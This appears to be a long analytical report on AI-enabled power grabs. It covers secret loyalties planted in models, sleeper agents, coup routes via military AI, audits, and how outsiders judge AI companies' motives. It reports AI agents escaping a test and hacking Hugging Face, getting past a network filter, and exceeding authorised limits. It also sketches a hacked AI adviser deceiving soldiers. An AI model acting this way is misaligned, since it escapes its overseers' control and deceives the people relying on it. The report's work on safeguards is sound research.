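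**Secret loyalties.** A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, trained into an AI system, to serve one person or group. The system would appear to work for the army or ministry that bought it. Forethought thinks an executive at a leading AI company is the most likely culprit. In 2025 it judged that secretly doing this to a prominent system would be very difficult, because it would take a lot of technical work and the deceptive behaviour that developers could then train into a model was easy to discover. It would become less difficult if AI took over AI research, because an executive would no longer need human engineers to cooperate or keep quiet, and each generation of AI could pass the loyalty on to the next.

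This is the most speculative part of the report. Researchers have built "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they can act on them. But these laboratory demonstrations fall far short of showing that a hidden loyalty could survive several generations of retraining and get past inspectors looking for it.

**Exclusive access.** Plotters with powerful AI are less dangerous if their opponents have it too. Access can narrow to one company if it pulls ahead of the others, or to a few people within a company. AI companies use their models for months before releasing them, and some employees work with versions that have few safety restrictions. As models become more dangerous, companies will have good reasons to let fewer people use them. Forethought expects chief executives and heads of state to be the hardest people to deny access. It adds that human researchers will no longer need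 access once AI does the research.

A few companies already dominate AI hardware. Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, according to Stead and Hobbs, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. This concentration also restrains some people who might try to take power, because if an AI company rents its computers, their owner can switch them off.

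The dangers reinforce one another. An executive whose AI engineers obey only him can tell them to build secret loyalties into AI systems, and if he alone has the best AI, nobody else may be able to detect those loyalties.

### From advantage to seizure

Plotters could take power without automating a whole army. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and in some, a few battalions were enough because they kept other units from intervening. Forethought describes four ways to take power with military AI and proposes a rule against each.

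| Route | What it depends on | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| One person commands the machines | Autonomous forces that obey a single leader | Divide command so that nobody controls enough force for a coup |
| The machines have a secret loyalty | A hidden master outside the chain of command | Use AI from several independent developers to build them |
| Someone hacks the machines | Far better cyber capabilities than the defenders have | Use the best AI to secure critical systems before such capabilities spread |
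| Someone builds a private force | AI that can design and manufacture weapons without human workers | Require government oversight of weapons development |

The first three routes work only if armed forces have already automated much of their fighting. An army could block them by keeping enough human units to intervene, but it might then expect to lose to a foreign army that had automated more. A private force does not depend on the army's choices, but factories and materials limit it until robots can do most of the building.

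AI could also help with older methods of taking power. Governments have many legal powers that they seldom use because they lack the staff, and cheap AI labour would let a leader investigate every opponent. Soldiers in established democracies rarely join coups, partly because they expect other soldiers to stay loyal, but AI advice could change that expectation. In another of Forethought's scenarios, officers who fear that the civilian government will endanger the country hack the AI adviser that most of the armed forces use. They have it tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded, and nobody in the armed forces puts up serious opposition. The plot doesn't require robot soldiers, but it does depend on the armed forces getting their advice from one source.

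### Losing control without a coup

In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, published by 80,000 Hours, Hadshar argued that slower changes, such as rising inequality and the erosion of people's ability to understand what is going on, could be as dangerous as a coup. In one scenario from the interview, the United States still holds elections, but the candidate who offers the most generous material benefits wins, and people accept this because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy, chooses what to invest in and shapes what everyone else hears and believes.

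*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if nobody seeks power. It argues that economies and states have served human interests only because they needed human participation. Once machines do the work better and more cheaply, firms and governments that keep relying on people will lose to those that don't. Companies will also use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, so people cannot easily protect their economic position by voting.

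This is harder to prevent than a coup, because there is no plotter to catch and each step may look sensible. It is also harder to be sure about. In *AI and democracy*, Page (2026) describes a bad scenario and a good one in which citizens use AI agents to check politicians' claims against the evidence and their past statements, which now takes time and expertise. That would help voters in Hadshar's scenario notice the oligarchs. But they would still need a way to make the oligarchs give up control, and better information would not restore the leverage people lose when nobody needs their work.

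### How likely is it?

In November 2026, Forethought's newsletter carried *Paths to extreme power concentration*, by a writer who posts on LessWrong as nonplus. The post puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company account for about 8 percentage points of that.

The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that someone solves the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. If there is an even chance that both happen, the probability of these routes is about 11 or 12%, and that of the company routes is about 4%. If alignment fails, a small group might still attempt a coup, but the AI could then take power from them.

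Most of the 23% involves a head of government. The largest share comes from an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and the next largest from a democratic head of government who teams up with a leading AI company. Company leaders acting alone account for less because their own government can see them becoming too powerful and has the means to stop them. A head of government already has an army, a police force and a plausible legal claim to their obedience.

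In the route that contributes most to the 23%, a small group that already rules a country extends its power over everyone else, so the figure is not the probability of an AI-enabled coup. Audits of American AI companies would do little to stop such a group.

The figures combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates, and nonplus says the ranges are wide. Breaking a guess into parts can expose a mistake, but it does not supply evidence. Suppose a plot has to pass four stages and the forecaster gives each a 70% chance. Its overall chance of success is then 24%. At 60% a stage it is 13%, and at 80% it is 41%. Hardly anyone can tell just by thinking about it whether an event that has never happened has a 60% or an 80% chance.

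*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026) argues that a precise figure can make a vague intuition look like the product of a tested method. The essay is about human extinction, but the argument also applies to estimates of the chance that a few people will use AI to take power. The essay also says that governments owe the public an explanation when they restrict people's freedom, and that a forecaster's number doesn't provide one.

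Forecasters improve by learning when they were wrong. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, explains that the psychologist Philip Tetlock made forecasts testable by defining the event with an objective measure, setting a deadline, and waiting. "Controlling the future" has no agreed measure, and the deadline for superintelligence is the end of the century. Harford describes a project that also forecasts smaller AI disasters, which people can observe and may learn from about the larger ones. Something similar might work for power. Forecasters could predict whether, by a given date, an army will put autonomous weapons under one person's command or a government will take over an AI company.

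IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a larger survey, a 2026 MIT study in which 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk over three anonymous rounds. They gave the centralisation of power more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even with cost-effective countermeasures. But the study counted losses above $100 billion as a catastrophe, a much lower threshold than permanent control of the world by two dozen people. The survey supports taking the risk seriously but neither confirms nor refutes the 23%.

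The ranking of the routes is more useful than the percentages because it comes with a reason that readers can judge. That reason is good as long as the government can see what the company is doing. If an executive could hide how capable the best model was, or sell the state an AI with a secret loyalty, the government might not notice until it was too late. Cotra's scenario, in which a company controls the state through the AI that the state buys, depends on the government not noticing. If secret loyalties will be easy to plant and hard to find, company leaders should get a larger share.

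### AI that puts the law above its owner

Cotra proposes requiring companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. Companies would also need internal controls that make it difficult for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly train a model to do otherwise, and a third party would verify both. Forethought wants similar rules in government contracts for buying AI and in model specs, the documents in which companies describe how their AI should behave.

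Such a rule would help most where the order is plainly illegal, such as one to surround a parliament. AI systems that followed it would refuse some orders to help with a coup, much as reluctant soldiers have. But some steps towards a coup may be legal, possibly including planting a secret loyalty in an AI system. Forethought therefore wants a separate rule that AI must refuse to help plant one, along with logs that people review afterwards. A plot can also look like lobbying or ordinary security work in any single conversation and become visible only across many.

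Law-following AI also protects better against a company than against a head of government, so it is weakest against the routes to power that nonplus considers most likely. A president may have a great deal of legal authority over the army, which a chief executive lacks, and may be able to change the law, appoint the judges who interpret it or declare an emergency. In a constitutional crisis, each side claims the law supports it, and a leader with good AI could produce a very persuasive legal argument for his own side.

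Armed forces may also resist coup-proof AI. Today's military AI follows instructions, and human operators are responsible for staying within the law. A coup-proof system would sometimes have to refuse a commander who insisted that his order was legal. Many officers would not want a machine to make that judgement in a war, and a wrongful refusal could lead to deaths.

Dividing command seems more promising, because it requires less of the machine. Orders above a certain scale could need approval from several senior officers, perhaps with a judicial veto. A leader would again need the cooperation of several people who could refuse. But a dozen officers are easier to replace, bribe or frighten than a hundred thousand soldiers, and emergencies would give leaders a reason to bypass them.

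### Audits and several suppliers

The proposed defence against secret loyalties is an alignment audit, an investigation into whether a model has hidden objectives. Forethought argues that auditors should come from outside the company and be able to examine the model's internals and training data. Ideally, they would also see the training code and the full record of who changed it. Auditors may find traces of tampering in those records even when the finished model passes every behavioural test.

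Companies have commercial reasons to withhold that material, and giving an auditor full access creates another way for a competitor or a foreign government to steal it. If a company refuses, Forethought proposes giving an internal team full access and an outside team less, but an internal team is a poor safeguard when the company's chief executive is the suspect.

Timing and skill are bigger problems. Armed forces would probably inspect a system when they buy it, but the tampering may have happened several model generations earlier, in a model that never left the company. If that company is far ahead of its competitors, its own AI may be the only one good enough to inspect its products. So audits have to start while detection still works and companies still have similar capabilities, and they have to cover the models that companies use internally. Even then, an inspector can report only that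 he found no tampering, which doesn't prove there was none. Strong security against insiders would help by making loyalties harder to plant in a model, provided it also applied to senior executives.

Buying from several suppliers limits the damage if an audit misses something. If one company's machines turned on the government, another company's might still defend it. An army could also use one supplier's AI to inspect another's. But the suppliers have to be independent of each other. If they all use the leading company's AI to design their weapons, the same flaw could appear in all of them. Having several suppliers is a good safeguard while their systems are about equally good. It becomes much weaker once one company pulls ahead, because a general facing a dangerous enemy will want to use the best system everywhere.

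### Sharing access

Cotra's other proposal would require companies to sell any model they use internally. Newspapers, opposition parties and other governments could then use AI as good as the companies' own. The rule is simple and directly targets the gap between insiders' and outsiders' access to AI.

If the company may sell a restricted model and keep the unrestricted one, insiders keep the most dangerous capabilities to themselves, but if it must sell the unrestricted one, criminals can buy help with hacking or weapons. Ball argues that the American founders wanted to set power against power, not to scatter it as widely as possible. In his view, a society has not found the right balance if any malicious person can easily harm thousands or millions of others, or if a single company or oligopoly controls the economy.

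Forethought suggests that companies should ideally give the public access to general AI abilities, such as strategy and intellectual work. Where that is too dangerous, it suggests giving access to many people inside the company, to its auditors and oversight bodies, and to both the executive and the legislature. The legislature would then have AI advisers as good as the executive's, even though the public would not. This works less well when one party controls both branches or when the executive decides who gets a security clearance.

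Equal access to a model also doesn't guarantee equal power. A company could obey Cotra's sales rule and still run a million copies for itself while the legislature could afford only a thousand. The company would therefore also need to disclose how much computing power it uses and for what, which Forethought also recommends. The rule would have little effect if a government took over all advanced AI development, because no independent company would be left to sell anything. This is one reason Forethought advises against centralising AI development unless other dangers make it necessary.

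### Could a leader simply remove the safeguards?

Forethought admits that a determined leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to power, but gives reasons to build them anyway. Some safeguards cannot be removed without other people's consent. A government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself, although it can threaten the supplier or change the law. Stead and Hobbs call the recent dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War a "warning shot" for how such risks might arise.

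Many leaders might also seize power only if they had an easy opportunity. An executive who had to dismiss the auditors, alter the logs and persuade the security team would have many chances to reconsider, and other people would have many chances to notice. This is probably the best argument for imperfect safeguards, which are worth having even if they wouldn't stop the most determined plotter.

Another hope in the report is that powerful people will support limits because none of them knows who will be in a position to take over. That reasoning holds today, while several companies are close together in AI development. It weakens for anyone who starts to pull ahead, so they should agree on limits before anyone knows who that will be. 80,000 Hours knew of only a few dozen people working to reduce the risk of AI-driven power concentration, and fewer who did so full time.

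### Fear as a reason to take power first

Warnings about coups can also make a coup more likely. Someone who is convinced that somebody will end up controlling everything, and who trusts himself more than his rivals, has a reason to make sure it is him. He may sincerely dread a dictatorship and conclude that only he can prevent it.

In one scenario from Forethought's report, the fictional Nathan Reeves directs a government project to build superintelligence. He fears that Pentagon officials will turn it into a weapon, so he has his AI workforce make every future system secretly loyal to him. When the president moves to escalate a conflict abroad, Reeves sends robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state. At each step, he could have said he was protecting the world from someone worse.

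The two routes that nonplus considers most likely are an autocracy winning the race and a democratic leader taking power. The prospect of the first is the obvious reason for a democratic leader to team up with the best AI company, keep its work secret and demand quick obedience from its systems. Each of those measures might be defensible, but together they create the conditions for the second.

The danger may still be real and worth discussing. An autocracy with a decisive lead would be a disaster for everyone outside it and most people inside it, and a democracy might have to accept some secrecy and haste to prevent that. But every rival can make the same argument about himself, and outsiders cannot check who is right. Yudkowsky holds himself to the same rules he would ask al-Qaeda programmers to follow, and this principle favours safeguards that also bind the people who propose them. A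 chief executive who warns about coups can let outsiders audit his own access to the company's models, and a president who fears a foreign dictator can accept that nobody, himself included, should have sole command of the AI systems.

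## How can an outsider tell power-seeking from good faith?

Leaders of AI companies often say that nobody should hold unchecked power over AI, themselves included. A sincere leader and a power-seeking one would both say this, and both would seek money, talent and influence.

Outsiders can't easily tell how far to trust stated motives, as Ngo pointed out in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), which he wrote while working at OpenAI. He wrote mainly about AI safety groups because he thought the public already expected companies to seek power. To learn anything about motives, an outsider has to find things that sincere leaders do much more often than ambitious ones.

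### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether or not it is true. A costly signal is an act that is evidence of motives because an insincere actor would have to give up too much to do it.

The figures below are invented to illustrate the difference. An observer starts out thinking a leader is equally likely to be sincere or ambitious. Here "sincere" means that he wants AI to go well whoever ends up in charge, and "ambitious" means that he wants control for himself.

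| | Sincere leaders who do it | Ambitious leaders who do it | Chance of sincerity if he does it | Chance of sincerity if he doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a safety statement | 95% | 85% | 53% | 25% |
| Makes a large sacrifice | 40% | 10% | 80% | 40% |

Suppose there are 100 sincere leaders and 100 ambitious ones. If 95 of the sincere leaders and 85 of the ambitious ones make the statement, then 95 of the 180 who make it are sincere, or about 53%. If only 40 of the sincere leaders and 10 of the ambitious ones make the sacrifice, then 40 of the 50 who make it are sincere, or 80%. Refusing to make the sacrifice is only weak evidence of ambition, because most sincere leaders would refuse too.

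An observer's conclusion also depends on how much they trusted the leader beforehand. A suspicious observer who gave him a 20% chance of being sincere would raise that only to 50% after the sacrifice, so two reasonable people can watch the same event and still disagree about him.

An act is evidence of good faith only to the extent that a power-seeking leader would be less willing to do it than a well-meaning one, so even an expensive act can reveal very little. For example, a power-seeking leader also wants AI that obeys him, so he will gladly pay for research that keeps models under control. Both kinds of leader will also comply if regulators or customers force a company to act. Giving other people the power to inspect the company, publish what they find or stop a project should be more revealing, because a power-seeking leader would lose some of the control he wants.

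### Promises that came due

In July 2023, OpenAI promised that over four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to the problem of controlling AI much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had been struggling to get computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power and never given it anything close to the promised 20%.

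OpenAI said it was integrating the work into its wider research, which can be a sensible way to organise it. But the promise had also brought good publicity and helped with recruitment in 2023, and other work seems to have taken priority when computing power ran short. The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023 would be only 2% of a total ten times as large.

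OpenAI's exit agreements are harder to excuse. Vox reported in May 2024 that the company had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it and not to reveal that promise. If they refused, they risked losing shares they had already earned. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back any such shares, that he hadn't known about the clause and that it should never have been there. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take them back. OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from them.

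Perhaps the company's lawyers wrote aggressive terms that its leaders signed without reading. Even so, the agreements suppressed the evidence that an outsider needs most. When former employees said nothing, outsiders couldn't tell whether they were satisfied or afraid of losing their shares.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The argument for the change is that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones will set the pace of AI development.

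That may well be right, but Anthropic had competitors in 2023 as well. A less flattering reading is that the promise was easy to keep while dangerous models were far off, and that Anthropic withdrew it when it might soon have had to act on it. Anthropic at least made the change openly, in a document that anyone could compare with the old one. Many sincere leaders would have done the same under that pressure, so the change is only weak evidence of motives. It is much better evidence of how far outsiders can rely on a voluntary promise its maker is free to rewrite.

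### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra*. Anthropic's models had also got into outside organisations' systems during tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

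On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got past a network filter during training and queried an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. The Associated Press instead linked the wider pause to incidents in the summer, when OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards. At the end of the month, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

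These decisions involved a sacrifice, since two weeks is roughly a sixth of the lead if the leading companies are about three months apart. They are also evidence against the idea that the companies' talk of danger is only marketing, because a company that didn't believe its own warnings would have been more tempted to fix the filter and carry on.

But an ambitious leader would also have had good reasons to pause. Agents that break into other organisations bring lawsuits and investigations, and customers don't want a model that exceeds its instructions. Someone who hoped to rule through AI would be especially keen to fix one that disobeyed. Suppose that 80% of sincere leaders and 60% of ambitious ones would pause after such incidents. An observer who started at even odds between the two would then, on seeing a pause, put the chance that the leader was sincere at only 57%.

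The August pause was also short. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it lifted the hold on its largest run. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is somewhat better evidence of good faith, because OpenAI gave up a planned product. Outsiders still can't tell how badly the model did in the tests, or whether OpenAI would have released it if the summer's incidents had stayed secret.

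### Letting outsiders in

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a more revealing promise in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. He committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators who can publish what they find reduce a company's control over what the public learns about it.

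Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October. They feared that evaluators might reveal trade secrets or take them to competitors. That fear is reasonable, but a detail of how a company trains a model can be both a trade secret and a reason to think the model is dangerous. Anthropic said that Reuters' description did not fit all of its discussions. OpenAI said that it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports.

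Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was also awkward. It named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, and Anthropic will pay for the evaluation, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. More than a hundred researchers and practitioners had just signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which includes the condition that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess.

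Anthropic came much closer to keeping its promise on 15 October, when it announced terms with METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers.

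Other evaluators have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report, needs the company's approval before it can publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything, because some information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors.

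Even under METR's terms, Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it, a serious weakness that Gyges (2026) had pointed out a month earlier in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. METR also discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

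The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how dependence on a company's goodwill can affect an evaluator. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But Reuters reports that they also acknowledged worrying that a harsh report might deter companies from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents, and that this worry influenced what they wrote and redacted.

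OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. The main terms were as follows:

- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. It sets its own priorities within that run.
- Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
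- Transluce will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed all four choices but argued that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge. Evaluators get the access OpenAI thinks each assessment needs, which is less than an employee has. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. OpenAI presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, the voluntary safety agreement that it and five other companies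 signed in September. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier and stronger pledge.

OpenAI was also under pressure by then. California had just sued it over the Hugging Face attack and what the state's attorney general counted as 80 incidents of "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A company in that position would want respected evaluators whatever its motives. A better test will be whether OpenAI lets an evaluator publish embarrassing findings unaltered and then invites that evaluator back.

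### People who leave

Employees see far more of a company than any evaluator does, and some have risked their own money to speak out. Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement in 2024, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's net worth. Few people would risk that much for a belief they didn't hold. OpenAI later said it would not take the shares.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years working on the early stages of model training there and at OpenAI. NDTV reported that he left before his shares vested. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He denied that the industry's warnings were a marketing stunt. He wrote in a thread, quoted in Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*, that executives tone down their fears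 for the press and express them more strongly in private.

Coxon joined Anthropic because of its reputation for safety and found its efforts sincere, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal article. He still concluded that no company could develop advanced AI responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, explains Coxon's reasoning that researchers see the hazards clearly but carry on because they think a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

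Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". An employee gains little by saying this about his employer, so his statement is good evidence that he means it. Coxon's praise for Anthropic's sincerity is credible for a similar reason, since it did not strengthen his case for leaving.

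Other departures are much harder to interpret. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the beginning of October 2026. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He says the company told him, only verbally and without details, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026).

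OpenAI's research leaders replied that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described. They denied that the firings were related to raising safety concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

Nobody outside can check either account, because OpenAI has not published its investigation. Some evidence favours the company. Korbak had earlier written in public that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad he was allowed to say so (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*). He also feared that OpenAI would use the firings as a pretext to pull back from METR, but six weeks later it signed a new agreement with METR. But unless OpenAI explains exactly what the three did wrong,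 the remaining staff will learn that talking to outside evaluators is risky, even if the dismissals were justified.

People who leave a company are also an unrepresentative sample, because those who are content tend to stay. Those who stay have shares that may make them rich. An outsider should give more weight to specific claims that others can check than to the number of people on either side.

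### Scorecards

Independent scorecards avoid some of these problems by asking every company the same questions. The Future of Life Institute's summer 2025 index gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, and xAI and Meta a D each. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. The grades depend partly on what companies choose to report. OpenAI's answers in the institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) list the American and British AI safety institutes, METR and others as outside testers of its o3 model, but they don't show what OpenAI would have done if the results had been bad. The Future of Life Institute also campaigns for regulation, so it is not a neutral judge.

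Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models scores companies on how much they disclose. Its *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave OpenAI zero for explaining how it acquires training data, after the company offered a general sentence about public information, partners and users. The average score across companies fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, while IBM scored 95. IBM is not racing to build the most capable models, so it has less to hide from competitors.

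Both scorecards measure conduct, so a patient company that wanted power could earn good marks while it waited for a chance to take it. They are most useful for catching changes. If a company stops disclosing something, it has to explain why, and a reader can judge the explanation without knowing the chief executive's character.

### What evidence about motives can settle

So many insiders have given up money or embarrassed their employers to warn about the danger of AI that there is good enough evidence to reject the idea that the warnings are a sales pitch nobody inside believes. Evidence can also expose particular acts of bad faith, and OpenAI's exit agreements come close to being one. But it cannot show what a leader would do with a decisive advantage, because someone who is sincere while he has rivals may change his mind when they are gone.

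Judging one leader's character doesn't settle much either. If an observer is 80% confident that each of the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI is sincere, and these judgements are independent, the chance that all five are sincere is only 33%. Boards and investors can also replace a trustworthy leader, and the successor would inherit the models, the computers and any access to government that the leader had built up.

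Leaders can also do harm together without any of them being greedy or dishonest. In a column on Coxon's resignation, the political researchers Sharma and Monalisa argue that each company can consider itself responsible while the race as a whole remains irresponsible. They ask why companies competing for capital should decide how fast to proceed, and why the public should have to rely on employees speaking out to learn that something is wrong.

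Ngo observed that people often judge a policy by its effect on the balance of power, even when the arguments for it are good. He thought this habit useful because arguments are often excuses for seeking power. Outsiders could judge a voluntary check, such as METR's place inside Anthropic, in a similar way. If the evaluators' findings began to harm the company, a sincere company would probably keep them, while an ambitious one would remove them, which no law currently prevents.

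## What do the struggles for control of the AI companies show?

The people who run AI companies also have to judge one another's motives, and they know each other far better than outsiders do. Several times they have decided they couldn't trust whoever was ahead and started another company. Many of their private messages became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. They are better evidence than speeches, because the writers had no public audience in mind. But most of the writers were bargaining over money, jobs or control, so they had reasons to slant what they wrote.

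### One company to check another

In May 2015, a year after Google bought DeepMind, Altman, who was then running the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that probably nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The message is the earliest in *OpenAI Email Archives*, a LessWrong collection of emails from the court case and OpenAI's own posts.

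A month later, Altman proposed that a foundation should own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Where it wasn't obvious what that meant, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied, "Agree on all". By November, the plan was a board of Altman, Musk, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and two outsiders whom the board would elect. Both versions would have taken the decision away from Google without giving the public any part in it.

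OpenAI's founders described their aim more broadly to the press. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, told *Wired* in 2016 that AI should extend the wills of individual people. He argued that if many AI agents had about the same abilities, they could keep any one bad actor in check. But two months earlier, Sutskever had told his colleagues that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI, because an unscrupulous person with enough hardware might use their work to build something unsafe. He said openness would help with recruitment until then. Musk answered "Yup". Sutskever's worry was reasonable, but the public heard much more about OpenAI's openness than about the plan to become less open.

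Musk's fear of DeepMind seems to have been real. In a February 2016 email about salaries, he told Brockman and Altman that OpenAI had to hire the best people in the world or DeepMind would beat it. He wrote that DeepMind was "causing me extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He had no obvious reason to invent this, since Brockman and Altman already agreed with him. He later told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that he had also worried that Larry Page, Google's co-founder, didn't take AI safety seriously enough.

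The founding of Anthropic fits the pattern less well. Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that OpenAI's deal with Microsoft was not why he left. He said it was unproductive to argue with "someone else's vision" and better to leave with people you trust and carry out your own. He hoped that competitors would copy Anthropic if it behaved well. In a 2025 interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, he said that the leaders of an AI company must have sincere motives. That remark implies distrust of the people he left at OpenAI, but he described Anthropic more as an example for OpenAI to follow than as a counterweight to it. He also gave these accounts years after leaving, as the head of a competitor.

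Musk told Carlson in April 2023 that he would try to create "a third option" besides Google and the partnership of OpenAI and Microsoft. He accused OpenAI of training its AI to lie and promised one that would seek the truth. In a post answering his lawsuit, OpenAI (2024) dates the start of xAI to March 2023. That same month, Musk signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter, which asked every AI company to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. A pause would have suited a company that had not yet trained anything, but most of the more than one thousand people who signed had no such company.

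### Who would control OpenAI?

By 2017, OpenAI's leaders had concluded that they needed far more computing power. That July, Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI should grow from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible, and that someone could eventually build artificial general intelligence (AGI) with less than $10 billion of hardware. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Sutskever also wanted an "overwhelming hardware advantage". He wrote that exclusive access to chips from the startup Cerebras would put OpenAI far ahead of the competition.

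OpenAI then had 55 employees and was less than two years old. Its founders had started it because they feared what Google might do with a large lead, but one of them was now planning how OpenAI could gain such a lead itself. The memo fits Ngo's description of structural power-seeking, though nothing in it suggests greed.

Musk, Brockman and Sutskever agreed that a nonprofit might no longer be the right structure for OpenAI. Brockman sketched a plan for it to become a for-profit company in 2018 and later a government project, for which he put question marks instead of a date. On 11 August, OpenAI's software beat top professional players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. Musk called the win the "triggering event" for the next step, and the three began to negotiate over who would control the new company.

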